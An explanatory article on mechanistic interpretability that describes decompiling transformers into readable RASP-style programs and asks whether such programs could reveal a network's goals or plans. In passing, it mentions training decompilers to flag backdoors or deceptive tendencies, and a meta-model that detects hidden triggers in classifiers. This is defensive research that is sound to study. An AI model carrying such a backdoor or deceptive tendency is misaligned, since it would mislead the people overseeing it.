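# Can readable programs extracted from neural networks describe their goals and plans?

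## What is a readable intermediate program, and what is it asked to show?

A neural network computes its outputs from its inputs using a very large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets these weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good enough, so an engineer can look up every weight in a finished network and still not know what steps it takes to reach an answer. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those steps, and one line of work in the field tries to recover them as a program that carries out the same computation and that a person can read. The usual language for these programs is RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

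The question is whether such a program could show a network's goals and plans. As a working definition, a plan is an internal representation of future actions or outputs that helps cause the current action or output. A goal is what a system's choices are directed at. This definition leaves open whether a goal must exist as a separate item inside the system, a point on which philosophers and engineers disagree.

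After training one network to translate the weights of other, much smaller networks into RASP, Hannes Thurnherr compared the translation to turning a binary file into assembly code, which spells out a processor's instructions one by one. He argued that this makes the algorithm easier to follow, but that a reader with a billion lines of such code would still be far from understanding anything as complex as a goal or a plan unless somebody built further abstractions on top.

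His own programs were much shorter. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, worked with programs of 5 to 12 lines, and 73% of the translations computed the same function as the original. They still thought it wrong to call the output human-readable, because a person could need minutes to work out what one program did. At two minutes per ten lines, one reader would need about 380 years without a break to work through a billion lines, even if distant lines never interacted. Thurnherr and Riesen also suggested training the decompiler to flag particular features, such as backdoors or deceptive tendencies, instead of producing the full program, though this would leave the user with no derivation to check.

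The hope of reading networks as code predates RASP. In 2018, Daniel Filan of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) published a blog post on the subject, announced in CHAI's *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). A later post by another writer, *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, sums up Filan's proposal as a procedure that analyses a network and outputs pseudocode for how it makes decisions. Filan allowed the pseudocode to use high-level names such as "sort" or "detect cats" if each name could be expanded into further pseudocode, down to pieces small enough to work through with pen and paper within an hour. Putting the pieces back together had to produce the original network, or one so close that the differences did not matter.

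That nesting is roughly what Thurnherr found missing above RASP. It would make a billion lines manageable, because nobody would read them all at once. But training selects for performance, not legibility, so a network may not divide into parts worth naming, and a faithful translation might be spaghetti code. In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Filan argued that the translation method should rest on a trusted algorithm and generally should not itself be a machine-learning system. Thurnherr's decompiler is a machine-learning system, so its output needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

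### Intermediate representations

A compiler turns source code into instructions that a processor can run. Most compilers first produce an intermediate representation, in which each instruction typically performs one basic operation. LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, is built around such a representation, so many programming languages can share the same analyses and target many kinds of processor. Tools for studying finished software use the idea in the other direction. Radare2, for example, translates machine code into an intermediate language and runs its analyses on that.

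An intermediate representation makes a program easier to analyze, but the analyst still has to work out what the program does. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an application sends a user's password to a stranger's server. No single line of the intermediate code shows this, so the analyst has to trace the password through the variables and operations, which is far easier than tracing it through raw machine code.

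A program extracted from a network is an intermediate step between the weights and a statement such as "this network counts letters". It must represent the weights accurately and be simple enough for a reader to get from it to such a statement. Copying every weight into a program's notation would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone understand the network. If a ten-line program gave the same answers as the network by different steps, it would be easy to read but wrong about how the network produces them.

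Interpretability researchers were already describing networks with circuits, which are sparse graphs of the parts of a network that matter for some behaviour. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that a circuit usually holds for inputs of one length and one template, whereas a program gives a single procedure for every length. They extracted such programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way. Researchers looking for plans and goals inside large models have mostly worked without such programs, so the evidence on extraction and on planning comes from different networks and methods.

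### What a transformer computes

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and converts each into a vector, or list of numbers. It also encodes each token's position. Every layer then adds its output to these vectors, one per position. This running sum is called the residual stream. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Tracr* as a type of memory through which earlier layers pass information to later ones.

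Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between positions. Write $x$ for the matrix with one row per position. A single attention head computes

$$A = \text{softmax}(x\,W_{QK}\,x^{T}), \qquad \text{output} = A\,x\,W_{OV},$$

where $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are matrices of weights. The product inside the brackets gives a score to every pair of positions. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. The head then hands each position a weighted average of what $W_{OV}$ extracts from the others. Several heads run side by side and their outputs add up. In a language model, a mask restricts each position to itself and the positions before it.

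The other kind of layer is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. It works on each position separately, so it moves no information between tokens. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets the negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. With enough width, an MLP can approximate almost any function of the vector at its position. After the last layer, a final matrix converts each vector into scores for the possible next tokens. To produce text, the software picks a token, appends it and runs the network again.

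Trained networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, by giving the features overlapping directions. This is called superposition. It leaves single neurons without a single meaning, so a network cannot be read just by labelling each dimension of its residual stream. For example, a plane has two dimensions but can hold three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, a measurement along the second direction gives the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5, when it would be 0 without interference. If the features seldom occur together, a later step can remove this interference by discarding negative values, and the plane then holds all three features with little error. But neither axis of the plane corresponds to a single feature. Programs consist of named variables, and in a network with superposition it is not obvious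 what the names should be attached to.

### RASP, and a letter count by hand

Recurrent networks, an older design, have long had a simple theoretical counterpart in finite-state machines. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed a programming language, RASP, as a counterpart for transformers. On an input of length *n*, a RASP program handles only sequences of length *n* and *n*-by-*n* matrices. It starts from two sequences: `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1.

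Elementwise operations transform sequences position by position, as in `indices + 1`, and correspond to MLP layers. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a yes-or-no condition, and marks, for each query position, the key positions that satisfy the condition. The resulting matrix, a selector, corresponds to an attention pattern. `aggregate` takes a selector and a sequence of values, and averages the values marked in each row. If the values are 10, 20 and 30, and the three rows mark the first value, the first two and all three, the result is 10, 15, 20.

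RASP has no loop whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer runs a fixed number of layers. It therefore cannot express an instruction like "keep going until the list is in order." It also cannot express a planner that tries one option after another until something works, at least within a single pass through the network. Such a planner would have to stop at a depth fixed in advance or spread its search over many generated tokens.

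For a full example, take the word "hello" and count, at each position, how often that position's letter occurs in the word. The program has two lines:

```
same_tok = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist     = selector_width(same_tok)
```

The first line compares every letter with every other. Each row of the selector belongs to the position whose letter the program is counting:

| | h | e | l | l | o | Marks in the row |
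|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **h** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **e** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **l** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **l** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **o** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second line counts the marks in each row, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. Models that generate text need a variant of RASP. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a causal one, in which no operation can use later positions and the last output is the predicted next token. The first "l" would then match only itself, and the same two lines would produce a running count of 1, 1, 1, 2, 1.

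The second line of the program needs a count, but attention heads compute averages. The solution is to place a marker at the start of the sequence and have every position select it along with its own matches. Over the selected positions, the head then averages values that are 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. For "h", which selects the marker and itself, the average is 1/2. For "l", which selects the marker and two letters, it is 1/3. In general, a position with *w* matches gets *x* = 1/(1 + *w*), and an MLP recovers the count as *w* = 1/*x* − 1.

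Weiss and colleagues also trained transformers on this counting task, with the marker in place and with the single layer and single head that the program calls for. The best of these networks was right on every test item, and its attention pattern matched the selector even though it hadn't been trained to do so. The RASP program for sorting needs two layers, but networks with one layer still averaged 99.0% accuracy. They appeared to exploit the limited alphabet by counting how often each symbol occurs, then working out locally which symbol belongs at each place. The two-layer program sorts correctly but doesn't describe how these networks sort, and a researcher who checked only the answers would have missed the difference.

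Elementwise operations can make a RASP program hard to read. Weiss and colleagues left these operations practically unrestricted because an MLP can approximate almost any function. A program may therefore contain a line that applies some function *f* at every position, with everything of interest hidden in *f*. The selectors still show where information moves, but what *f* does with it may be as hard to understand as the original weights.

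"Thinking Like Transformers", which introduced RASP, says that a strong language model could not be written in any programming language, and it covers only tasks that a person knows how to code. That remark is about writing programs, whereas extraction starts from a network that already works. Still, it suggests that a faithful program for a language model would be enormous, or would keep most of its content in unexplained functions. Lindner and colleagues add that a RASP selector either marks a position or does not, and the program returns definite symbols, while parts of a language model often just raise or lower the probability of certain words.

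### Tracr: from program to weights

A RASP program shows how many layers and heads a transformer would need, but RASP did not come with a way to produce the weights. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, produces them. It first turns the program into a graph, which for the letter count runs from `tokens` to `same_tok` to `hist`. It works out which values each variable can take, given a finite alphabet and a maximum length, and translates each operation into an attention head, an MLP or both. It then assigns these blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on. Next it lays out the residual stream, reserving a set of directions for each variable through the whole network, at right angles to those of every other variable. Last, it writes out the weight matrices.

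*Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023), a Cambridge master's thesis, traces the word "hello" through the compiled transformer. The residual stream has one direction for each possible letter, one for each position, one for each possible count, and one that always holds the value 1. The attention head compares letters and produces the fractions 1/2 and 1/3. The MLP converts these fractions into counts, so the position of the first "l" ends up with a 1 in the direction for "count is 2" and a 0 in the other count directions. Anyone with the list of labels can read the answer from the vector. Tracr multiplies the attention scores by a large constant, 100 by default, before the softmax so that attention behaves like an all-or-nothing selector.

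Lindner and colleagues call RASP their high-level language and Craft, an internal format one level below it, their "assembly language". Thurnherr used that term for RASP itself. Both usages are fair, because RASP is high-level compared with the matrices of a network but low-level compared with a description of its goals, which does not exist yet. Baker was more hopeful about what programs could explain, and called decompilation into a program "the ultimate way of understanding a Transformer", because code is exact and people are used to reading it. He is plainly right about a two-line letter count, but readers needed minutes for a dozen lines of Thurnherr's output, which makes Baker's claim harder to accept for long programs.

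Tracr's networks have no superposition, which makes them readable but unlike trained networks. Lindner and colleagues therefore tried to induce it. In a compiled network that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x", they trained a single matrix to compress the 14-dimensional residual stream into fewer dimensions, leaving all other weights unchanged. Six dimensions were enough for essentially the same performance. With eight, the variables important to the task mostly kept their own dimensions, the directions for irrelevant letters disappeared, and the position codes ended up in overlapping directions.

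After compression, a compiled sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but the outputs of its layers no longer matched those of the original. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, stayed around 0.8. The original network had marked each token's destination with a separate direction for every possible place, while the compressed one apparently used a single number. The program was therefore no longer an exact description of the network, even though the researchers had written the program themselves, trained only one matrix, and penalised departures from the original layer outputs.

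The main use of compiled networks is to test interpretability methods. A method's account of a network normally can't be checked against the truth, but a compiled network comes with the program that made it. Lindner and colleagues want success on such networks to count only as a minimum requirement. Compiled networks are simpler than trained ones, and their variables align neatly with the dimensions of the residual stream, so a method may succeed by exploiting that alignment. They also doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model.

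## Can a program be recovered from a network built to contain one?

Tracr's networks come with their programs, so researchers can use them to train a decompiler as well as test one. A neural network that learns to translate weights into code needs many thousands of examples, but researchers have fully described only a few trained transformers. Generating random RASP programs takes little compute, and Tracr turns each one into a matching set of weights.

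### Decompilers trained on compiled networks

To build their training set, Thurnherr and Riesen used a generator that keeps a pool of variables, which at first holds only `tokens` and `indices`. At each step, it picks one of five RASP operations, favouring those that people use most in hand-written programs, and fills in the arguments at random from variables of the right type. It then adds the result to the pool as a new variable. After a while, the generator begins to remove variables once an operation has used them. Since operations often take several inputs and always return one output, the pool shrinks to a single variable, which is the program's output.

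Many random programs are useless, so the researchers ran each one on test inputs and threw out those that crashed the compiler, took minutes to compile, grew too long or ran into a known limitation of Tracr. About 533,000 programs remained. Each compiled into a transformer with 8 to 42 weight matrices.

The decompiler is an encoder-decoder transformer modelled on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system. The encoder reads the compiled network as a sequence with one token per weight matrix. To make each token, the researchers flattened the matrix into a vector, padded it to a standard length and attached a label giving its shape, position and role. The decoder then writes RASP code using four tokens per line, one for the operation and three for its arguments, with blanks for any that are unused.

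The decompiler exactly reproduced about 30% of 1,000 new programs when it was given the correct preceding tokens before each prediction. When it had to continue from its own output, as it would in real use, it exactly reproduced 26%, and 73% of its programs computed the same function as the original.

The gap between 26% and 73% exists because programs with different text can produce the same output for every input. In one pair, the first version applied `abs(x)` and the second applied "x if x is positive, otherwise 0". These differ for negative numbers, but x was a count from `selector_width` and could never be negative. Reordering lines that don't depend on each other also leaves the result unchanged.

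Swapped lines probably also explain why functional equivalence was only 41% in the seemingly easier setting, where the decompiler always received the correct preceding lines. Suppose the original program defines A and then B, but the decompiler predicts B for the first line. It then receives A as the correct first line and predicts B again for the second, so the assembled output defines B twice and never defines A. If the decompiler received its own first line instead, it could continue with A and produce a working program.

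The 73% figure probably overstates the decompiler's ability a little. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the dataset, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% had duplicate code. Random programs often compute the same simple functions, so a decompiler can score a match by writing a common one. Thurnherr at first suspected that trivial programs, which return nothing at any position, explained the matches that weren't exact, but on inspection he found that the decompiler had also recovered more complex functions.

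Exact recovery also gets harder very quickly as programs grow. A nine-line program has 36 tokens. If each token had the same independent chance *p* of being right, an exact-match rate of 30% would mean *p*<sup>36</sup> = 0.3, so *p* is about 0.967. At that rate, a 100-line program would be recovered exactly about once in 650,000 attempts. The rate of functionally equivalent recoveries should fall more slowly, but it should still fall for the same reason. The decompiler's size is another obstacle. The best decompiler had roughly a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it could decompile, and at that ratio a network with a billion parameters would need a decompiler with a trillion.

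### Baker's harder cases

Baker also reported 73%, but for the share of individual tokens his decompiler got right. It recovered only 0.4% of programs perfectly. Lack of scale doesn't explain this, since his model had 774 million parameters and he had about 900,000 examples of up to 15 lines each. His decompiler predicted the whole program in one pass, so it could not base each line on the ones before it. His scoring also compared programs position by position, so one missing line made the lines after it count as wrong. These two choices may account for much of the gap between his results and those of Thurnherr and Riesen.

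His decompiler had most trouble with `Map`, an elementwise operation. Tracr merges operations that can run at the same time into a single MLP, so a `Map` can disappear into the MLP of a neighbouring `aggregate`. When the decompiler detected a `Map`, it often assigned it the wrong function. This matters because elementwise functions can contain most of the important parts of a RASP program.

Baker then moved towards more realistic weights in two steps. He first compressed the residual stream with a trained matrix, as the designers of Tracr had done. He then trained networks from random starting weights to imitate compiled ones, and called these "natural" models. He trained a separate decompiler for each kind of network:

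| Networks | Tokens right | Programs over 90% right | Programs fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 73.0% | 13.3% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 66.4% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| "Natural" | 60.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

It's hard to tell how much of this decline comes from the weights. Compressing or retraining a network takes minutes of computing time, so Baker had only 150,000 distinct compressed networks and 71,000 natural ones. The decompilers memorised their training examples, and he couldn't tell whether compression or a flaw in the dataset was the cause.

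The natural models also differed from ordinarily trained networks, because Baker trained them to match the output of every block in the compiled original. This imposed the program's intermediate steps, whereas ordinary training corrects only the final answer and leaves the network free to reach it another way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses another technique to translate compiled transformers into ones whose weights are distributed like those of trained networks. Such networks would be a useful test for a decompiler trained only on Tracr's output.

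A meta-model is a network that takes another network's weights as input. Most work on meta-models has aimed to predict simpler properties than a program, such as the settings used in training or the accuracy on a test set. Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* names Lauro Langosco, one of Baker's supervisors, and his colleagues as an exception, because they used meta-models to generate RASP. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco and colleagues also trained a meta-model to flag image classifiers with a hidden trigger without generating a program. It was over 99% accurate when the triggers resembled those in its training data.

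Plain Tracr networks may not need a learned decompiler. Their variables don't overlap and their MLPs act as lookup tables, so a decompiler could in principle use fixed rules to recover the operations block by block. This would come closer to meeting Daniel Filan's demand for a trusted algorithm. Baker considered this approach but rejected it because the rules would fail on any network that Tracr hadn't compiled.

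### Networks trained to convert into code

Fixed rules can also work on trained networks if the designer restricts in advance what training can produce. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) modified the transformer so that it could still be trained by gradient descent, the usual method, and then converted automatically into a discrete program. They called the results Transformer Programs. Friedman and colleagues trained their networks rather than starting from compiled ones, although Baker described the work as a decompiler for Tracr.

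Each module has to select specific inputs and write its output to its own location, so a finished network can always be converted into a program without guesswork. A learned decompiler, by contrast, might produce the wrong program. However, the method works only on networks built for it, so it can't explain an existing language model.

In *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (2025), Lai-Dang, Kang and Son extended the approach, aiming to bridge the gap between performance and interpretability. They changed how training moves from soft mixtures to definite choices. Early on, the network can blend several possible inputs for a module, so that training can compare them. Later, a different sampling rule pushes the network towards a single input.

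Both versions mostly handle variables that take a limited set of values, such as symbols from a fixed alphabet. Like the RASP programs they build on, Transformer Programs "are not designed to be size-invariant" (*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, 2024), so a program learned on short inputs is not guaranteed to work on longer ones.

### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these ideas to ordinary numbers. Its Discrete Transformer replaces the vector in the residual stream with a list of separate numerical variables. In a standard transformer, if one layer adds 3 and another adds 4 along the same direction, later layers can read only the sum, 7. The Discrete Transformer appends each new number to the list, so later layers can read both the 3 and the 4. This prevents superposition, but the list grows with every module.

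Each attention head in this design picks one position, either the current one or an earlier one, and copies a value from it unchanged. Small MLPs do the arithmetic, and each normally takes two variables and returns one. A final layer computes the answer as a weighted sum of the variables.

Choosing one variable from a list is an all-or-nothing step, but gradient descent needs gradual ones. The researchers therefore used a temperature, a number that controls how much weight the network gives its top-scoring option. If two options score 2 and 1, dividing the scores by a temperature of 10 before an ordinary softmax gives them weights of 0.52 and 0.48. At a temperature of 0.1, the first option gets more than 0.9999. The temperature falls from 10 to 0.1 during training, with a sampling rule taken from Lai-Dang and colleagues. The networks learned to give good answers somewhat before their internal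 choices became definite.

To extract the program, the researchers checked on a validation set whether each attention head always looks back by the same number of positions, or selects the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each small MLP, they recorded inputs and outputs and ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data. The software they used, PySR, repeatedly generates new formulas from earlier candidates and keeps the better ones. The procedure then works backwards from the answer, replacing each variable with its definition until only the original inputs are left.

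The method can find only the kinds of attention head on its list of hypotheses. Some heads matched neither pattern, but in the cases the researchers traced, nothing later in the network used their output. When the researchers added two tasks, looking up a value by its key and taking a running average, they first had to add new kinds of head to the list. A larger network may contain kinds of attention that nobody thought to test for.

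#### A worked example

In one task, the network receives a string of bits and must output 1 wherever the current bit differs from the previous one. This function is called XOR. Leaving out the code that sets up the arrays, the extracted program is:

```
V0 = x[t]
V1 = x[t-1]
V2 = x[t-1]
V3 = 3.57 * (V1 - 0.41) * (V0 - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56*V3 + 0.17*V0 + 0.10*V2 + 0.07*V1
```

Two heads fetched the same previous bit, so `V1` and `V2` are identical. Substituting `V3` into the last line and multiplying out gives

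$$y_t \approx 0.99\,x_t + 0.99\,x_{t-1} - 2.00\,x_t x_{t-1} + 0.01.$$

Up to rounding, this is the formula that Zhang and colleagues obtained by automatic simplification, $x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$. It gives the right answer in all four cases:

| Current bit | Previous bit | Extracted code | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.01 | 0 |

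Nothing in the code says "different". The reader has to recognise the formula, and here a line of school algebra is enough. Another of the extracted programs is much less friendly. It keeps a running sum modulo 3, meaning the remainder after division by 3. If *s* is the previous remainder plus the next number, the code comes to approximately

$$0.155\,s - \frac{0.66}{s+0.59} - \frac{0.56}{s-2.53} + 0.90.$$

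For *s* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, this gives 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1 to within about 0.01. No other sums can occur, so the program is correct. At *s* = 5 it would give 1.33, but the remainder is 2. PySR had found a curve through five points, and a reader would probably have to tabulate its values to see that it computes a remainder.

The formula also contains divisions, while the small MLP it describes has only weighted sums and a simple nonlinear function. The formula therefore reproduces the MLP's outputs without showing how the MLP computes them. Zhang and colleagues draw a related distinction when they say that Transformer Programs are meant to translate the network's forward computation faithfully, while their own method is meant to recover a more abstract program.

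#### Results and failures

The benchmark has 29 tasks. The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers. On the other four, their accuracy was 99% for binary addition, 98% for checking whether parentheses balance, 67% for dividing binary numbers by three and 2% for simulating motion in a magnetic field. The errors were small on the remaining five tasks, which involve continuous quantities such as the height of a falling object. MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks, managed binary addition but can't handle continuous quantities.

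The four failures seem to have come from training rather than extraction. The networks' training errors on these tasks were far higher than on nearly all the others, so they had not learned the tasks properly, which is a drawback of the constraints. A similar problem appeared with the parity of three bits, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd. Small MLPs failed at this when they read two variables but succeeded when they read three. However, reading more variables makes the search for a formula harder, so a designer can't simply raise the limit for every task.

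The good result, 20 out of 24, is also partly due to a benchmark selected to suit the method. The researchers left out tasks whose rules PySR's standard operators can't express, such as recognising palindromes.

Some of the programs depend on the length of the training sequences, normally ten. In the program for a running total, the network writes the totals after the ten inputs, one at a time. To find the next number to add, it looks back nine positions from the latest total. With twenty inputs, the right number would be nineteen positions back, so the program would add the wrong one. A person reading the code could spot this at once, which is a point in favour of readable programs, but the code is not a general procedure for adding up a list.

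The length of a program depended on the network as well as the task, so even a trivial function could produce a lot of code. The extracted code for adding the last two numbers was 22 lines long in the smallest successful network and 123 in the largest one tested, mostly because spare modules duplicated each other's work. In a four-layer network, penalizing the final layer's weights during training cut the code for this task from 78 lines to 22 with little loss of accuracy.

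Zhang and colleagues also showed that they could steer a network towards a different program for the same task. To find the larger of two numbers, a network normally used its MLPs to compute $x_{t-1} + \text{ReLU}(x_t - x_{t-1})$, where ReLU replaces a negative number with zero. When they removed the MLPs, an attention head picked out the larger number and copied it. Each program correctly describes the network it came from, but because constraints can affect which program a network learns, a program from a constrained network is weak evidence about how an unconstrained transformer would do the task. Huang and colleagues worked on the harder problem of extracting programs from transformers trained in the ordinary way, using D-RASP, a dialect of RASP they designed for such transformers.

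None of these experiments required planning. The network that simulated a mass on a spring, for example, could compute each value from the two previous values and the current input, as $y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$, without representing any later value. The random programs used to train decompilers are even less informative about goals, because nobody wrote them to achieve anything. A more relevant test would be to write a small planner in RASP with a fixed search depth, compile it, and ask people who see only the decompiled code to identify the planner's goal.

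## Can a program be recovered from an ordinarily trained small network?

The networks in the previous section either came from a compiler or had a design that forced them into program form. Huang and colleagues instead trained small networks with the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They used standard training methods and looked for programs inside the networks only afterwards. As far as they know, nobody had converted ordinarily trained transformers to RASP before.

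The method first rewrites the whole network as a program, using fixed rules. The resulting program is accurate but can run to millions of lines. The method then deletes and simplifies lines for as long as the program still gives the same answers as the network. The first step is close to the trusted algorithm that Daniel Filan asked for. The second step relies on training, so its result needs checking against the network.

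### Variables and operations in D-RASP

A D-RASP program has two kinds of variable. An activation variable holds a vector for each position in the input, and a selector holds a number for each pair of positions. Every program starts with two activation variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position, `token` has a 1 in the entry for the token there and 0 in the others, and `pos` does the same for the position's number. With an alphabet of 26 letters, `token` has an entry for each letter (plus a few for special markers), so a reader knows what every entry means.

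Superposition makes it hard to say what the names in a program should refer to. D-RASP avoids this problem because its names refer to tokens, positions, and quantities computed from them, rather than to directions in the residual stream.

`select` takes a query variable $v_q$, a key variable $v_k$ and a matrix $A$. It computes a score for position *i* looking at position *s*:

$$\alpha(i,s) = v_q(i)^{\top} A\, v_k(s).$$

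If both variables are `token`, then $A$ is a table with a row for each query token and a column for each key token, and the score is the entry in that row and column. A table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere gives a pair of positions a score of 1 if they hold the same token and 0 otherwise. `select` can also leave out the query and score each key by itself.

`aggregate` adds up one or more selectors, turns the total into weights with a softmax, and averages a variable *w*:

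$$v(i) = \sum_{s \le i} a_{i,s}\, w(s), \qquad a_{i,s} = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha_1(i,s) + \dots + \alpha_p(i,s)\big)}{\sum_{s' \le i} \exp\big(\alpha_1(i,s') + \dots + \alpha_p(i,s')\big)}.$$

Unlike the original RASP, D-RASP allows any weight, because real attention heads often spread theirs unevenly over many positions. Elementwise operations again stand for MLPs and can apply any function. Finally, `project` converts a variable into scores for the possible next tokens:

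$$p(i) = A\, v(i).$$

The program adds the scores from all its `project` lines and applies a softmax to get a prediction. When several next tokens can be correct, it instead uses a sigmoid, which gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each token.

### Rewriting the whole network

Let $E$ be the matrix that converts tokens into vectors, and $P$ the matrix that does so for positions. Before the first layer, the residual stream at position *i* is $E\,t_i + P\,p_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ are the values of `token` and `pos`. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying their two vectors with a matrix $W$ between them. Since each vector is a sum of two terms, the product has four:

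$$t_i^{\top}(E^{\top}WE)\,t_s \;+\; t_i^{\top}(E^{\top}WP)\,p_s \;+\; p_i^{\top}(P^{\top}WE)\,t_s \;+\; p_i^{\top}(P^{\top}WP)\,p_s.$$

Each term becomes a `select` line, with the expression in brackets as its matrix. The matrix products sum over the dimensions of the residual stream, so $E^{\top}WE$ has one row and one column per token whether the network used 16 dimensions or 256. A complete network with one layer and one head becomes 13 lines: four `select`, two `aggregate`, one elementwise operation, five `project` and the final prediction.

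Layer normalisation hinders this expansion. Before each attention layer and each MLP, the network subtracts the mean from a vector's entries and divides them by their standard deviation. For example, (3, 1) and (6, 2) both become (1, −1), whereas a linear operation would double its output when its input doubled. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so the contribution of one part can't be separated from the rest.

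Huang and colleagues therefore assume that they can replace the changing divisor with a constant. They prove that if this replacement makes no difference, the D-RASP program computes exactly the same function as the network. In practice it makes some difference, so they train the constants and check how often the answers stay the same. They cite Baroni and colleagues, who fine-tuned trained language models to satisfy the same assumption with little loss of performance.

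The rewritten program grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each layer, every head produces a new version of every existing variable, so with four heads, two variables become ten. If the translation also gives the MLP a separate function for each variable, ten become twenty. There are 200 variables after the second layer and 2,000 after the third. A head needs a `select` line for every pair of variables, so each head in the fourth layer needs four million lines. For two networks trained to find the most frequent letter in a string, the program had 56 lines with one layer and 16,201,616 with four.

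### Cutting the program down

To find out which lines matter, the researchers put a gate on each connection in the network. A closed gate replaces the connection's value with a constant, so the connection no longer carries information about the input. Training adjusts the gates and constants together to keep the output close to the original network's, while a penalty pushes the gates to close.

This is a causal intervention from research on circuits. The original technique learned a separate constant for each position, but Huang and colleagues use one constant for the whole sequence, so their pruned program doesn't depend on the length of the input.

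They also never write out the millions of lines. They first prune connections between whole heads and MLPs, then the separate paths through the remaining connections, and finally the query-key pairs within each head. Pruning a connection early removes every line that would have depended on it.

A stronger penalty gives a shorter program but usually a less accurate one, so the researchers try many settings. They count a decompilation as successful if some program reaches a match accuracy of at least 0.9, and then choose the shortest program that does. Match accuracy is strict because one wrong token anywhere in an answer counts as a mismatch. A program that agreed with the network on 99.8% of tokens, with independent errors, would match only about 86% of answers with 75 tokens and an end marker.

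The remaining lines still contain learned matrices. The method tries to replace each with a named one from a small library, such as `k==q` for "the same token" or `k==q-1` for "one position earlier". It accepts the replacement if match accuracy stays above 95% of its value after pruning. It also tries named functions for the MLPs, such as "harden", which sets the largest entry of a vector to 1 and the others to 0. If nothing in the library fits a matrix, the method pushes its entries towards zero and whole numbers, and a person has to read the result as a heatmap.

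The published programs still take a lot of work to read. Named primitives replaced 34% of their `select` operations, 30% of their `project` operations and 19% of their MLPs. The program for sorting numbers has only five lines, but one of them contains a learned matrix with more than 22,000 entries, so the line count is a poor measure of the work needed to read it. The matrix's pattern is fairly easy to recognise, since the highest scores go to numbers slightly larger than the current one.

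Replacing the learned matrices can also make a program less accurate. Match accuracy averaged 95% both before and after this step, but fell from 92% to 80% for one program and from 94% to 86% for another. The readable versions of these two programs are therefore below the researchers' threshold.

### Copying a string, line by line

One task is to copy a list of numbers in which no number occurs twice. The input has a start marker, the list and a separator, and the network must write the list again and finish with an end marker. Apart from some special treatment of the markers, the program that Huang and colleagues extracted amounts to this:

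```
1. s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
2. a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
3. s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
4. a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
5. logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
6. logits2 = project(op=(out==EOS))
7. prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has already written 14 and 23. Line 1 makes every position look at the one before it, and line 2 copies the token found there into `a1`. After the start marker, the variables are:

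| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
| `a1` | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |

The network is at position 7, where the current token is 23. Line 3 looks for a position where `a1` is 23, meaning one just after a 23. Position 3 is the only one. Line 4 fetches the token at position 3, which is 6, and line 5 gives 6 the highest score. The network writes 6, which is correct.

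At the separator, the program has no copied number to look up yet, so a special rule makes it fetch the first number of the list. After the network has written the last number, 9, the token that follows the original 9 is the separator, so no number gets a high score and the constant in line 6 gives the end marker the highest score.

Interpretability researchers already knew of this mechanism, called an induction head, and theorists had proposed that transformers would use it to copy unique tokens. The new result is that an automatic method recovered it from an ordinarily trained network and wrote it as code. The program gave the same answers as the network on 94% of inputs.

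The code also lets a reader predict where the procedure would fail. In the list 14, 23, 6, 23, 9, the number 23 occurs twice, so line 3 finds two positions and line 4 returns an even mixture of 6 and 9. The theory in *Born a Transformer* (2025) also predicts that retrieving the token after a given one is harder to extend to longer inputs when tokens repeat. Huang's group found an extreme case of this, in which their best network for copying strings of two repeated symbols got none of the longest strings right.

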